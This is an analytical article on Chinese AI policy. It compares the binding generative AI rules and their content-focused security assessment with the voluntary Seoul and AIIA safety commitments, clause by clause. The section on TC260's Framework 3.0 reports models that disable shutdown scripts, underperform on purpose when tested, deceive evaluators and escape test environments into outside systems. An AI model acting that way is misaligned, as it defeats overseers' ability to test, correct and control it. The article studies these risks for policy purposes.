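# China's binding generative AI rules and voluntary AI safety commitments: redundant or different?

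## What "safety" means in Chinese AI policy and in frontier AI commitments

Chinese companies that offer generative AI to the public work with two sets of safety documents, one legally binding and one voluntary. Seven Chinese agencies issued the binding rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the Interim Measures), in July 2023. Since 15 August 2023, companies have had to put public services through a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the internet regulator. In the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 (the Seoul Commitments), companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a voluntary domestic pledge, the AI Safety Commitments (the AIIA Commitments).

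Before Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer of large language models, may offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, the chatbot has to pass the security assessment. Zhipu was also the first Chinese company to sign the Seoul Commitments, as Matt Sheehan noted in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024). Whether this second safety credential adds anything to the first depends on what "safety" means in each. The answer matters to anyone comparing Zhipu with a Western company that signed the same pledge but never faced a Chinese regulator.

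### The institutions

Five bodies come up often. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, leads on generative AI. TC260, the national standards committee on cybersecurity, works under the CAC's guidance and writes the technical standards behind the security assessment. CAICT, a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), runs AI safety evaluations. It also leads the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), the state-guided body through which the 17 companies signed their pledge.

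The assessment therefore comes from the CAC's side of the government and the domestic pledge from MIIT's side. Sheehan pointed out in 2024 that several parts of the Chinese state are competing to lead on AI governance, so the two documents might overlap simply because neither bureaucracy wanted to leave the subject to the other. They might also reflect the bureaucracies' different jobs. CAICT's researchers approach safety as a problem for industry. In the preface to CAICT's 2026 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, they wrote that AI safety is harder to test than older kinds of network and data security, and that companies urgently need an overall framework for action.

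### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and readers have to infer which from context. In AI policy it can refer to anything from protecting a model against hackers to keeping politically sensitive text out of its answers. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sometimes translates it as "safety/security" rather than choosing one.

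For years the political meaning dominated. Senior Communist Party leaders had long called for AI that was *anquan*, reliable and controllable, but Sheehan read this as a concern with national security and sovereign control over the technology. China's first two AI regulations, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, required providers to complete "safety/security evaluations" to stop the spread of content that was politically sensitive or infringed on citizens' economic and social rights.

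The Seoul Commitments instead address frontier risk, meaning catastrophic harm from the most capable models, either because people misuse them (for biological, chemical or cyber attacks) or because humans lose control of them. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) sets the threshold for a catastrophe at billions of dollars of damage, in line with the top tier of China's natural disaster plan and with a Californian AI law. A chatbot could pass one kind of safety test by refusing to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen protests and still help someone break into a power company's network.

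In August 2024, Sheehan argued that Chinese officials had begun to use *anquan* in this second sense too. He traced how the change spread from scientists to officials. In 2021, Gao Wen, who directs a major AI laboratory and has lectured the Politburo on AI, co-authored a paper on an "intelligence explosion" in which a system improves itself far beyond human ability. In October 2023, Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative included a call to keep AI under human control. In July 2024, the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, called for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI.

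Sheehan's best evidence was the placement of that last sentence. The Party leadership had put it in a passage on public safety, after food and drug safety and biosecurity, and dealt with generative AI content in a separate section. He was therefore confident that *anquan* here did not mean censorship, but what it did mean was less clear. An official explainer listed jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, while an op-ed in the *People's Daily* came much closer to the Western idea of frontier safety.

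A month later, in an interview for Colville (2024), *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, Sheehan made the distinction more sharply. He thought that whether a company's model can produce deepfakes was a compliance issue for the CAC, while "AI safety" in the newer policy documents referred to AI escaping human control or to very large catastrophes. If he was right, the Chinese state used "safety" for two different agendas, and only the older one was backed by regulations.

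### Three frameworks in three years

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is the best record of how the newer agenda has grown. The committee has rewritten it every September since 2024.

In Version 1.0, TC260 already wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In *AI Safety in China #17*, Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, saw "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks" in the document. But Sheehan, looking back in a May 2026 ChinaTalk interview, *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, called it "super high level" and very light on such topics. Both views are probably fair, because the document described the scenario but offered little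 plan for dealing with it.

Sheehan and his Carnegie colleague Scott Singer found considerably more in version 2.0, as they report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025). TC260 now discussed the loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, which it warned extremists could obtain through AI systems. It proposed keeping such sensitive data out of training. To address loss of human control, it suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" in extreme situations. It also gave the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Its proposed countermeasure for these risks was more assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others, which Sheehan and Singer thought unsatisfying.

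They drew only cautious conclusions from this, because the framework covered nearly thirty risks without ranking them. Political content had been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns, and they did not expect that to change. People who had worked on the framework told Sheehan that frontier safety was on the agenda, but that they did not yet know what they thought about it.

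Framework 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026, as Xinhua reported in *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260 issued it in Chinese and English in a single document, and parts of its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) could appear in a Western laboratory's safety policy. In the preface, TC260 says AI is showing signs of recursive self-improvement, with models speeding up their own development, and leaves open whether the pace and direction will exceed human foresight and control. Version 1.0 placed the frightening scenario in the future, but TC260 now describes a trend that it thinks has started.

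In its section on model risks, TC260 lists models that break rules to finish a task, take system privileges without permission, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse users' instructions. A box gives examples from industry reports: a model that disabled the script meant to shut it down, models that deliberately did worse once they noticed a test, and models that broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to raise their scores. TC260 names no company, but the last example resembles the intrusion into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face by escaped OpenAI agents in July 2026.

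TC260 gives cyberattacks their own heading in its discussion of misuse. It distinguishes attackers who can now give AI orders in ordinary language from agents that start an attack on their own while pursuing a legitimate task. It also notes that users can remove the safeguards from open models, and that nobody can then send a fix to every copy.

The older meanings of *anquan* still apply, however. TC260 lists illegal output as a risk under both model security and training data. It also lists foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips and software, which no signatory of the Seoul Commitments would call a safety risk. In the opening principles, TC260 calls promoting AI innovation the first priority, a few lines before it calls for research into shared guidelines on catastrophic risk.

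Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that the framework is not compulsory but gives regulators a yardstick for judging companies (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). That makes it weaker than law, though a company that meets its regulator every week may not notice much difference. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies said oversight could combine companies' self-assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, from a CAC data centre, acknowledged that there is still no routine professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components or weak guardrails.

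### What Xi meant by control

Between the second and third frameworks, Xi took up the subject in his opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In the official English version, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), he asked countries to take "inherent and secondary risks" seriously and to make sure AI is "always under human control". Sheehan had already found the second phrase in the ethical norms that an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology issued in September 2021. The new part was a call to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the American AI safety institute MIRI, lists this call first among its evidence that Beijing wants to coordinate.

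Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies was less sure. Writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' reactions to the speech, she agreed that this was Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. But in Chinese policy, "control" has meant political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before, defined human control broadly enough to include preserving human judgment and power. She could not tell whether the leaders were worried about alignment, the problem of getting a model to pursue the goals its makers intend. The best hint she found was Xi's word "inherent", which might refer to flaws in the models themselves.

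Framework 3.0 partly clarifies that hint, although TC260 published it two months after the speech. "Inherent" and "secondary" are headings in its classification of risks. The "inherent" heading covers deceptive models and insufficient safety alignment in training, but also biased algorithms and the chip supply. Escape from human control is listed under "secondary", alongside effects on society, culture and the environment. TC260's principle on preventing loss of control also follows Xi's sentence almost item by item, from laws and monitoring to early warning, emergency response and human control. So the officials who turn slogans into standards included alignment when they elaborated on this one, but it is unknown whether Xi had it in mind.

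Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, focused less on the speech's vocabulary than on where safety came up in it. Leaders used to mention safety dutifully near the end of a speech. With Chinese models now close to the frontier, she saw a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". She also noted that China still makes only modest demands of the developers of underlying models.

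*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) includes two conference visitors' differing impressions of what safety means in Chinese AI policy. Paul Triolo thought that *anquan*, which had mostly meant public safety and social stability, was beginning to include loss of control and weapons risks. He also thought China had largely settled the debate over whether frontier AI needs dedicated safety institutions. Alvin Wang Graylin reported that the authorities still put information security and content first. His contacts close to the regulators described the working definition of safety as "security and information control", with little attention to weapons misuse.

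Triolo and Graylin disagree less than they appear to, because their evidence mostly concerns different people. Triolo's comes largely from research institutes and evaluators, especially the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and he concedes there is little public sign that the laboratory can demand access to a company's model before release. Graylin's comes from unnamed people around the regulators, and the regulators do have legal power. Events since July somewhat favour Triolo, because the CAC itself guided the work on Framework 3.0. But the framework is not binding, so it cannot show that Graylin was wrong about what regulators enforce.

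### Three answers and what they predict

One possible answer to the question about Zhipu's chatbot is that the pledge is redundant. The regulator already has power over the company, and if Wen is right about the yardstick, that power extends beyond the letter of the law. If the pledge is redundant, most clauses of the commitments should have a counterpart in the Interim Measures or their supporting standards. A company that signed should also test and publish roughly the same things as a competitor that did not sign but is under the same regulator.

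Others hold that the law and the pledges cover different risks, as Graylin's account implies. If so, meeting one standard should not guarantee meeting the other. A model could pass the assessment by answering political questions very well and still fail a test for help with cyberattacks. A company that kept its pledge would also have to do work that no Chinese official had asked for, such as publishing a threshold at which it would stop.

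Convergence is a claim about change over time, so comparing the texts once cannot settle it. If the claim is right, frontier risks will move from TC260's frameworks into its technical standards, and from there into what companies must show a regulator. There is a precedent in the standards for labelling AI-generated content, which Sheehan and Singer noted had gone from a plan to actual use within about a year of version 1.0. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, also writing for DigiChina, expected Xi's speech to bring more capability testing before release. But China's first national standards on AI security covered current harms and not frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. The convergence view will be hard to defend if a fourth framework covers loss of control more fully while the security assessment still checks mainly content and data.

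## What Chinese law requires of a generative AI developer

Article 2 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in Digital Policy Alert's English translation, limits the rules to services that generate text, images, audio, video or similar content for the public in China. Research, development and in-house use are exempt, so a company that has only trained a language model is not yet covered. The duties begin when the company opens the model to the Chinese public, whether through a chatbot or an API, the interface through which other firms' software calls the model.

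### Before launch

Article 4 prohibits a service from generating anything that subverts state power, undermines national unity, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or spreads false and harmful information. It also requires output to adhere to "core socialist values". The company must prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and privacy, and try to make answers accurate.

Articles 7 and 8 require the company to get its training data from lawful sources and to have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. If it uses people to label data, it has to give them clear rules, train them and check samples of their work. The exemption for training is therefore narrower than it looks, because these duties apply once a company launches a service. They cover only the data, and the Measures do not require the company to find out what dangerous things the finished model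 can do.

Article 17 adds the security assessment and algorithm filing, but only for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity". The April 2023 draft would have required an assessment for every public service, as the Library of Congress noted in *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized* (2023). The Measures do not define the phrase, which comes from a 2018 CAC regulation written mainly for forums, blogs and chat groups. It would be risky for the developer of a coding assistant to assume it is exempt, because the CAC has since applied the 2018 regulation to a small program inside WeChat that chats and makes pictures.

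### Three procedures that sound alike

Companies and journalists often write that a model is "registered" or "approved" in China, which can refer to any of three procedures.

Algorithm filing is the oldest of these requirements. The company enters details of its algorithm, such as its type and purpose, in a CAC registry that dates from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. An entry in the registry does not show that a chatbot has passed the security assessment.

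Filing a generative AI service is the demanding procedure. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known as TC260-003, instructs companies to assess their service against its tests and submit the report when they file.

The CAC's local offices handle registration, a lighter route for a product that simply calls a model another company has already filed. Companies can misjudge who qualifies. HexCode (2026) warned in *Key Takeaways from the CAC’s Latest Enforcement Cases*, a newsletter on Chinese data law, that a firm cannot leave all compliance to the model's developer, but added that not every product built on an API needs its own assessment.

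Someone comparing two Chinese companies should therefore ask which procedure each has completed. Only the second involves the full set of tests.

### What the assessment measures

TC260 published its tests as a technical document in February 2024. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced them in practice on 1 November 2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2025).

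Both versions use the same list of 31 risks. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, matter for services with higher stakes, such as medical information.

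No item mentions cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or loss of control. A tester could include a question about nerve gas under terrorism or national security, but the standard does not require such a question.

The company first checks its training data. It may not use any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy." It must then pass five sampling tests, whose main thresholds are the same in both versions.

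| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% clean |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% clean |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% clean |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions, from a bank of at least 500 | 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions, from a bank of at least 500 | at most 5% refused |

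The questions in the last test must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A model may refuse no more than 15 of the 300, so one that refused every political question would fail. The developer therefore has to teach the model to answer sensitive questions acceptably, which is harder than teaching it to refuse.

The test of 1,000 risky questions has a pass mark of 90%, so a model can give up to 100 bad answers and still pass. The result also depends partly on chance. A model that answers badly 11% of the time would still pass about one test in six.

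This is a sensible measure for most of the 31 risks, because an insulting or false answer usually does limited harm and total harm grows roughly with the number of such answers. The 90% also applies to the model's raw output, before the service's own filters remove anything.

Help with a weapon is different because an attacker needs only one good answer and can keep asking. If a model refuses nine out of ten such requests and each attempt is independent, an attacker has a 65% chance of success within ten attempts and a 99% chance within 44. An average can also hide failures on a rare topic. If a company added 20 weapons questions to a bank of 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them, and a model that gave full help on all ten would lose one percentage point.

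### What changed between the versions

In the 2024 document, TC260 told companies to pay close attention to long-term risks, including AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. TC260 attached no test to this passage, so a company could have met every numerical requirement without acting on it. The passage was the closest the assessment rules came to addressing frontier risk, but the drafters left it out of the 2025 standard, even as TC260 wrote more about the same dangers in its non-binding frameworks. Perhaps the drafters wanted to keep only what a company could test, but the standard gives no reason.

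They also dropped the requirement to assess the supply chain for chips and the rule that a company building on someone else's foundation model must choose one on file with the regulator. In 2024, companies had to take measures, such as suspending the user, when someone entered illegal content three times in a row or five times in a day. Now companies set these limits themselves and announce them.

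Some of the additions are about technical security. Companies must regularly check models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. A new section covers models that run on a phone or other device, where the provider needs a way to push security updates and keep logs. Services that handle several media must also sample more training data, because the 4,000 items now apply separately to text, images, audio and video.

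### How a recommended standard becomes binding

The T in GB/T stands for *tuijian*, "recommended", and the catalogue of the standards seller ChineseStandard.net lists GB/T 45654 as a recommended national standard. A company does not break the law merely by ignoring the standard. But Article 17 requires an assessment, and the Interim Measures do not set pass marks for it. The standard does, and its introduction states that it supports "filing and registration management". A company that wants officials to accept its filing therefore has a strong reason to use the standard, since officials already know it.

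Under the 2024 document, a company that did not conform on some point could report this and show that another measure worked as well. It could do the assessment itself or hire a third party. If it did the assessment itself, the legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legality had to sign the report.

How strictly officials apply these requirements is less clear. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft the 2025 standard, so large developers can probably reach its pass marks. The standard's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubted whether regulators could enforce its stricter parts when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

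### After launch

The Interim Measures make a provider responsible for its output as a producer of online content. When it finds illegal content, it must stop generating it, remove it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. It must also label generated images and video, protect what users type in and handle complaints. If regulators inspect the service, Article 19 requires the provider to explain where its training data came from, how much there is and how the algorithm works. This gives officials considerable access, but the article does not mention dangerous capabilities.

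The 2025 standard adds a safety assessment after every important model update. In September 2025, TC260 also issued guidelines for AI emergencies, with four severity levels and a procedure for notifying regulators. The only frontier risk they mention is an AI sharing hacking techniques, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

Article 21 refers regulators to the penalties in other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal information. If those laws have no suitable penalty, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to fix the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. The April 2023 draft included a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), but the final text dropped it, according to the Library of Congress. A suspension would cost a large developer far more than that fine.

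### What regulators punished in 2026

By early September, a national campaign against AI misuse had removed 5.61 million pieces of content and penalised more than 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) lists the targets as false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation of real people and content that violates minors' rights. The CAC also said the companies behind the largest chatbots, including ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, had tightened their review of training data and output.

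Those totals mostly concern what people did with AI. The CAC's list of ten cases from 15 September, which Xinhua reprinted as *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026), is more informative about the security assessment. Eight of the cases were about matters such as weak passwords, leaked data and the collection of customers' facial data. In the ninth, a company in Sichuan ran the WeChat program for chat and pictures without labelling its output or completing a security assessment, and regulators made it take the program offline. In the tenth, a company in Jiangsu had also done no assessment for its two websites, which passed users' questions to several large models through their APIs. Regulators warned the company and ordered it to correct the problem and deal strictly with the people responsible.

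So the CAC pursues companies that skip the assessment, even small intermediaries that haven't trained a model. But in both cases it cited "content security risk" as the danger. The CAC chose these ten cases as typical, and they may not represent everything it does, but a small firm can still see clearly from them what to worry about.

### What falls outside

Because the Interim Measures apply only to public services in China, a developer can train its most capable model and use it internally for months without an assessment, including to write code or help with research on its successor. If the model tried to copy itself during a test, the Measures would not require the developer to report it.

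Publishing a model's weights abroad is also outside the Measures, since it is not a service for the Chinese public. A group of Chinese legal scholars and industry figures wrote in *Science*, as summarised in *AI Safety in China #23*, that Chinese regulation focuses on service providers and exempts research and open-source release. They liked the effect on innovation but suggested more caution with frontier models, because misuse of open models could create "extreme risks". Two of them, Zhang Linghan and DeepSeek's Wu Shaoqing, share their names with drafters of the 2025 standard, so people close to the assessment probably know what it omits.

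Zhipu, which trades as Z.ai abroad, released its model GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and made the weights available for download two weeks later. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model carried out a complete software exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Zhipu said the model's cyber abilities had advanced faster than expected late in training. The Interim Measures did not require Zhipu to measure those abilities before releasing the weights.

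### New rules in late 2026

Three initiatives could change this picture, and they are at very different stages.

The Supreme People's Court has issued an opinion on AI disputes, *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), dated 7 September 2026. It guides courts nationwide but is not a statute, and the court notes that China still has no dedicated AI law. Unless a law provides otherwise, a developer is liable only if it was at fault. For example, a provider is liable for harm to someone's reputation or privacy if the victim notifies it and it fails to act in time. A user who deliberately prompts a model to produce infringing content can also be liable, according to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026). According to *技术不是“免责牌”* (2026), an account in the court's newspaper, the judges left some questions open, including whether companies may train on copyrighted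 work, because they saw no consensus yet.

To decide whether a developer was at fault, judges are to consider the potential risks, the precautions it took and what was technically possible. A voluntary safety commitment might be evidence that the developer knew of a precaution and had promised to take it. This is speculative, since the court mainly had in mind disputes over cloned faces, invented facts and self-driving cars. The opinion lets people seek a quick court order when AI-generated content threatens serious and irreversible harm, but only to protect personal rights, such as control over their own likeness.

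The export controls are still a draft, except for a registration requirement that is already in force. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). They invited comments until 15 November and had not issued a final catalogue as of 22 October. Since 16 October, exporters of the listed technologies have had to register when they sell a technology to a foreign buyer, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control.

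The ministries' draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict exports of AI-assisted tools for finding software vulnerabilities. In Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson justified this partly by the need to keep AI under human control, which makes the draft the closest thing to a binding Chinese rule on a frontier capability. But it restricts who may receive the technology and would not stop anyone from building it in China. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also reported a proposed ban on exporting the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, which is aimed more at guarding secrets than at preventing catastrophes.

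The draft would probably change little for open-weight models. The spokesperson said open-source releases would get automatic licences, usually as soon as the company reports them, and that technology already in the public domain would be exempt. Foreign customers could keep using a restricted model through an API or app, because the ministry does not count that as an export. The spokesperson did not say how officials would treat a general model like GLM-5.3, which can do some of the work of a hacking tool without being one.

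The broadest initiative is also the least advanced, and had no published text or date. In early November 2026, an official described plans for laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, along with safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of reports by Bloomberg and others. There is some reason for caution, because the article on AI that China added to its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 created no new obligations for developers, according to Concordia AI. But standards for the whole life cycle would have to cover development, which Article 2 now exempts. If regulators made those standards a condition of filing, as they did with the content tests, a developer might have to show what its model can do before releasing it to the public.

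## Comparing the voluntary commitments with the law, clause by clause

The companies that signed the Seoul Commitments have promised to find out what their models can do before releasing them, and to stop if they cannot make a model safe enough. The AIIA Commitments do not go as far and overlap more with existing law.

### The Seoul Commitments

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to the Seoul Commitments on 21 May 2024. Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory, although the organisers had approached others (Singer, 2025, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*). MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, along with Nvidia and the Californian start-up Magic (MLex, 2025).

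The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits each signatory to assessing the risks of its frontier models throughout their life cycle, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The signatory also promises to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them and describe how it will keep risks below them. If it cannot keep risks below the thresholds, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

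The company also has to publish a safety framework covering these steps. It may leave out details that would increase risk or reveal too much sensitive business information, but should still share those details with trusted actors such as its home government.

When the UK government announced the agreement, it highlighted the promise to stop and noted that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had made it too. But each company chooses its own thresholds, so one that set them very high could keep its promise without ever having to stop.

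### The AIIA Commitments

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) contains six promises. Signatories will appoint a safety lead and team, and have red teams (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) test models before each release or update. They will protect training and user data, secure their infrastructure, tell the public what a model can and cannot do, and research the safety of new applications such as agents and robots.

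The 17 original signatories include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek, ByteDance's cloud business, China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom. The three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul Commitments, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, also signed the domestic pledge. The other 14 have signed only the domestic pledge. Moonshot, which Singer counted among China's frontier developers, was not one of the 17.

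CAICT and several research institutes presented a revised text in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 under the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutions that represents China in international safety discussions. In *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) wrote that the revision puts slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation.

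In the bilingual text republished by Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site, the new version of the pledge adds a promise to assess and prevent the misuse of AI "in frontier fields" but drops a promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots. The dropped promise was the closest the 2024 text came to addressing loss of control, so the pledge has lost most of its reference to that risk.

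It is also unclear who the new version binds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) counts five new companies among its signatories, while Elmgren and colleagues noted that DeepSeek was missing. A reader replied under Elmgren and colleagues' article that there had been no second signing, only a plan for follow-up work. The December 2024 text is therefore the safer one to cite for DeepSeek.

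### How similar are the two pledges?

Singer compared the Seoul and AIIA texts in January 2025 and found strong similarities, including some identical language. Both included red-teaming, transparency about a model's abilities and limits, and internal teams responsible for safety. He thought the Seoul text had directly inspired the Chinese one.

He also found that the Chinese text went further on data and infrastructure security and had a specific line on open-source releases, an area where Chinese companies are strong. But it had no red lines (limits on risk that a company promises not to cross). Singer suggested that Beijing wanted AI to boost the economy and did not want to appear to be starting another crackdown on technology companies.

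The Seoul and AIIA commitments both cover red-teaming, but they differ in focus. Seoul signatories promise to test for "severe and novel threats". The AIIA text tells companies to concentrate on a model's understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on its performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. Such tests would be useful to a hospital, for example, but they need not reveal whether the model can help someone make a nerve agent.

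The AIIA signatories promise to set "realistic safety risk baselines", which sound a little like thresholds. But they do not commit to publishing the baselines or explaining what happens when a model crosses one.

### The clause table

A voluntary commitment is redundant only if the law requires the same act, for the same risk, at the same stage. For example, a legal requirement to test a model before launch would not make a commitment to test it during training redundant.

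In the table, "the law" means the Interim Measures, the GB/T 45654 standard behind the security assessment, and general rules on data and network security. It excludes Framework 3.0, which is not binding.

| Promise | Who makes it | What the law requires | Already required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect data and infrastructure | AIIA in detail; Seoul mainly for unreleased model weights | Lawful data sources, privacy, backdoor checks and general network security | Mostly |
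| Red-team models before release | Both | Tests for 31 risks, mostly about content, before launch and after important updates | Something narrower |
| Inform the public about capabilities, limits and safety measures | Both | Publication of a service's intended users and uses; test results go to the regulator | Something narrower |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | Seoul; the 2025 AIIA revision only in general terms | Nothing specific | No |
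| Set thresholds for severe risks | Seoul; AIIA has only undefined "baselines" | Pass marks for content and data | No |
| Withhold a model that is too dangerous | Seoul | Covered services must pass the assessment before launch, and regulators can suspend them | Something narrower |
| Stop developing a model that is too dangerous | Seoul | Nothing; development is exempt | No |
| Take safety measures when releasing open weights | AIIA | Nothing for the release itself | No |
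| Research frontier safety | Both | Nothing | No |

The AIIA commitments look most redundant on data security. They are more specific than the law in places, such as on encrypting business data, but Chinese authorities already police this area. A company that leaked its users' conversations would be in trouble with them whether or not it had signed the commitments.

The law and the voluntary commitments call for different kinds of public disclosure. Article 10 of the Interim Measures requires a provider to disclose its service's intended users and uses. The detailed results of the security assessment go to officials, so outsiders cannot use them to check a company's claims. A published framework would at least give customers and researchers something to hold the company to.

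Chinese law is stricter than the Seoul Commitments about withholding a model because it does not leave the decision to the company. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the CAC's filing system as the main clearance mechanism for generative AI services, whereas a Seoul signatory decides for itself whether its model is too dangerous. But the CAC's mandatory tests would not identify a model as dangerous in the sense the Seoul Commitments mean.

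A promise marked "no" in the last column can still be worth little. AIIA signatories promise only "appropriate" safety measures for open-source releases, and a company could probably satisfy that with a warning in the documentation. Legal scholars at Tongji University, whose work AI Safety in China summarises, argue that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open models or track their spread. They want a permanent centre for this and stricter treatment of powerful models that could do serious harm if misused, which would go much further than the pledge.

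Chinese law has no counterpart to the promise to stop development, but that promise has weakened in the West too. Zhang and colleagues note that in February 2026 Anthropic, citing collective action problems, dropped a commitment in its safety policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Chinese companies have little encouragement to be the first to pause. In September, Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms (The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026)).

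### Pledges as draft rules

A clause-by-clause table could miss the best argument for redundancy, which concerns who backs the AIIA Commitments. If the state guides the alliance and later turns its pledges into regulations, signing a pledge may only mean agreeing early to what the law will require.

The alliance is close to the state. New America's *Translation* (2019) called it "pseudo-official" because institutions led by CAICT had founded it. SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026) reports that at the alliance's February 2026 meeting, an MIIT official included stronger industry self-regulation among the priorities, and the head of CAICT then gave the alliance a similar task for the year.

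Voluntary commitments have also shaped binding rules before. Singer wrote that the recommendations and joint pledge AIIA working groups produced in 2019 and 2020 formed the foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

The 2019 draft of the pledge, which New America translated, only partly supports this. Its articles on privacy and discrimination have counterparts in the Interim Measures, as do parts of its article on transparency, since companies must explain their algorithms to inspectors. But these were common principles in AI ethics at the time, so regulators could have taken them from elsewhere. The draft does not include the Interim Measures' ban on politically sensitive output.

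Article 5 of the draft is the most useful test of whether AIIA pledges are draft rules. It asked companies to make sure that people could promptly take over an AI system, to avoid the effects of losing control of it. More than seven years later, the Interim Measures still do not require this. If the pledges are draft rules, regulators seem to have adopted only some parts of them. That makes the pledge a poor guide to what will become law, but it doesn't refute Singer, because the working groups' recommendations may have mattered more than the pledge itself.

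A more recent case is AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In early February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed agent safety commitments led by the AIIA. In April, TC260 listed agent safety as a priority for new standards. A major standards body then published a 90-page report that mapped 11 threats from agents and proposed eight standards, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* describes a policy document on agents issued by the CAC and other agencies.

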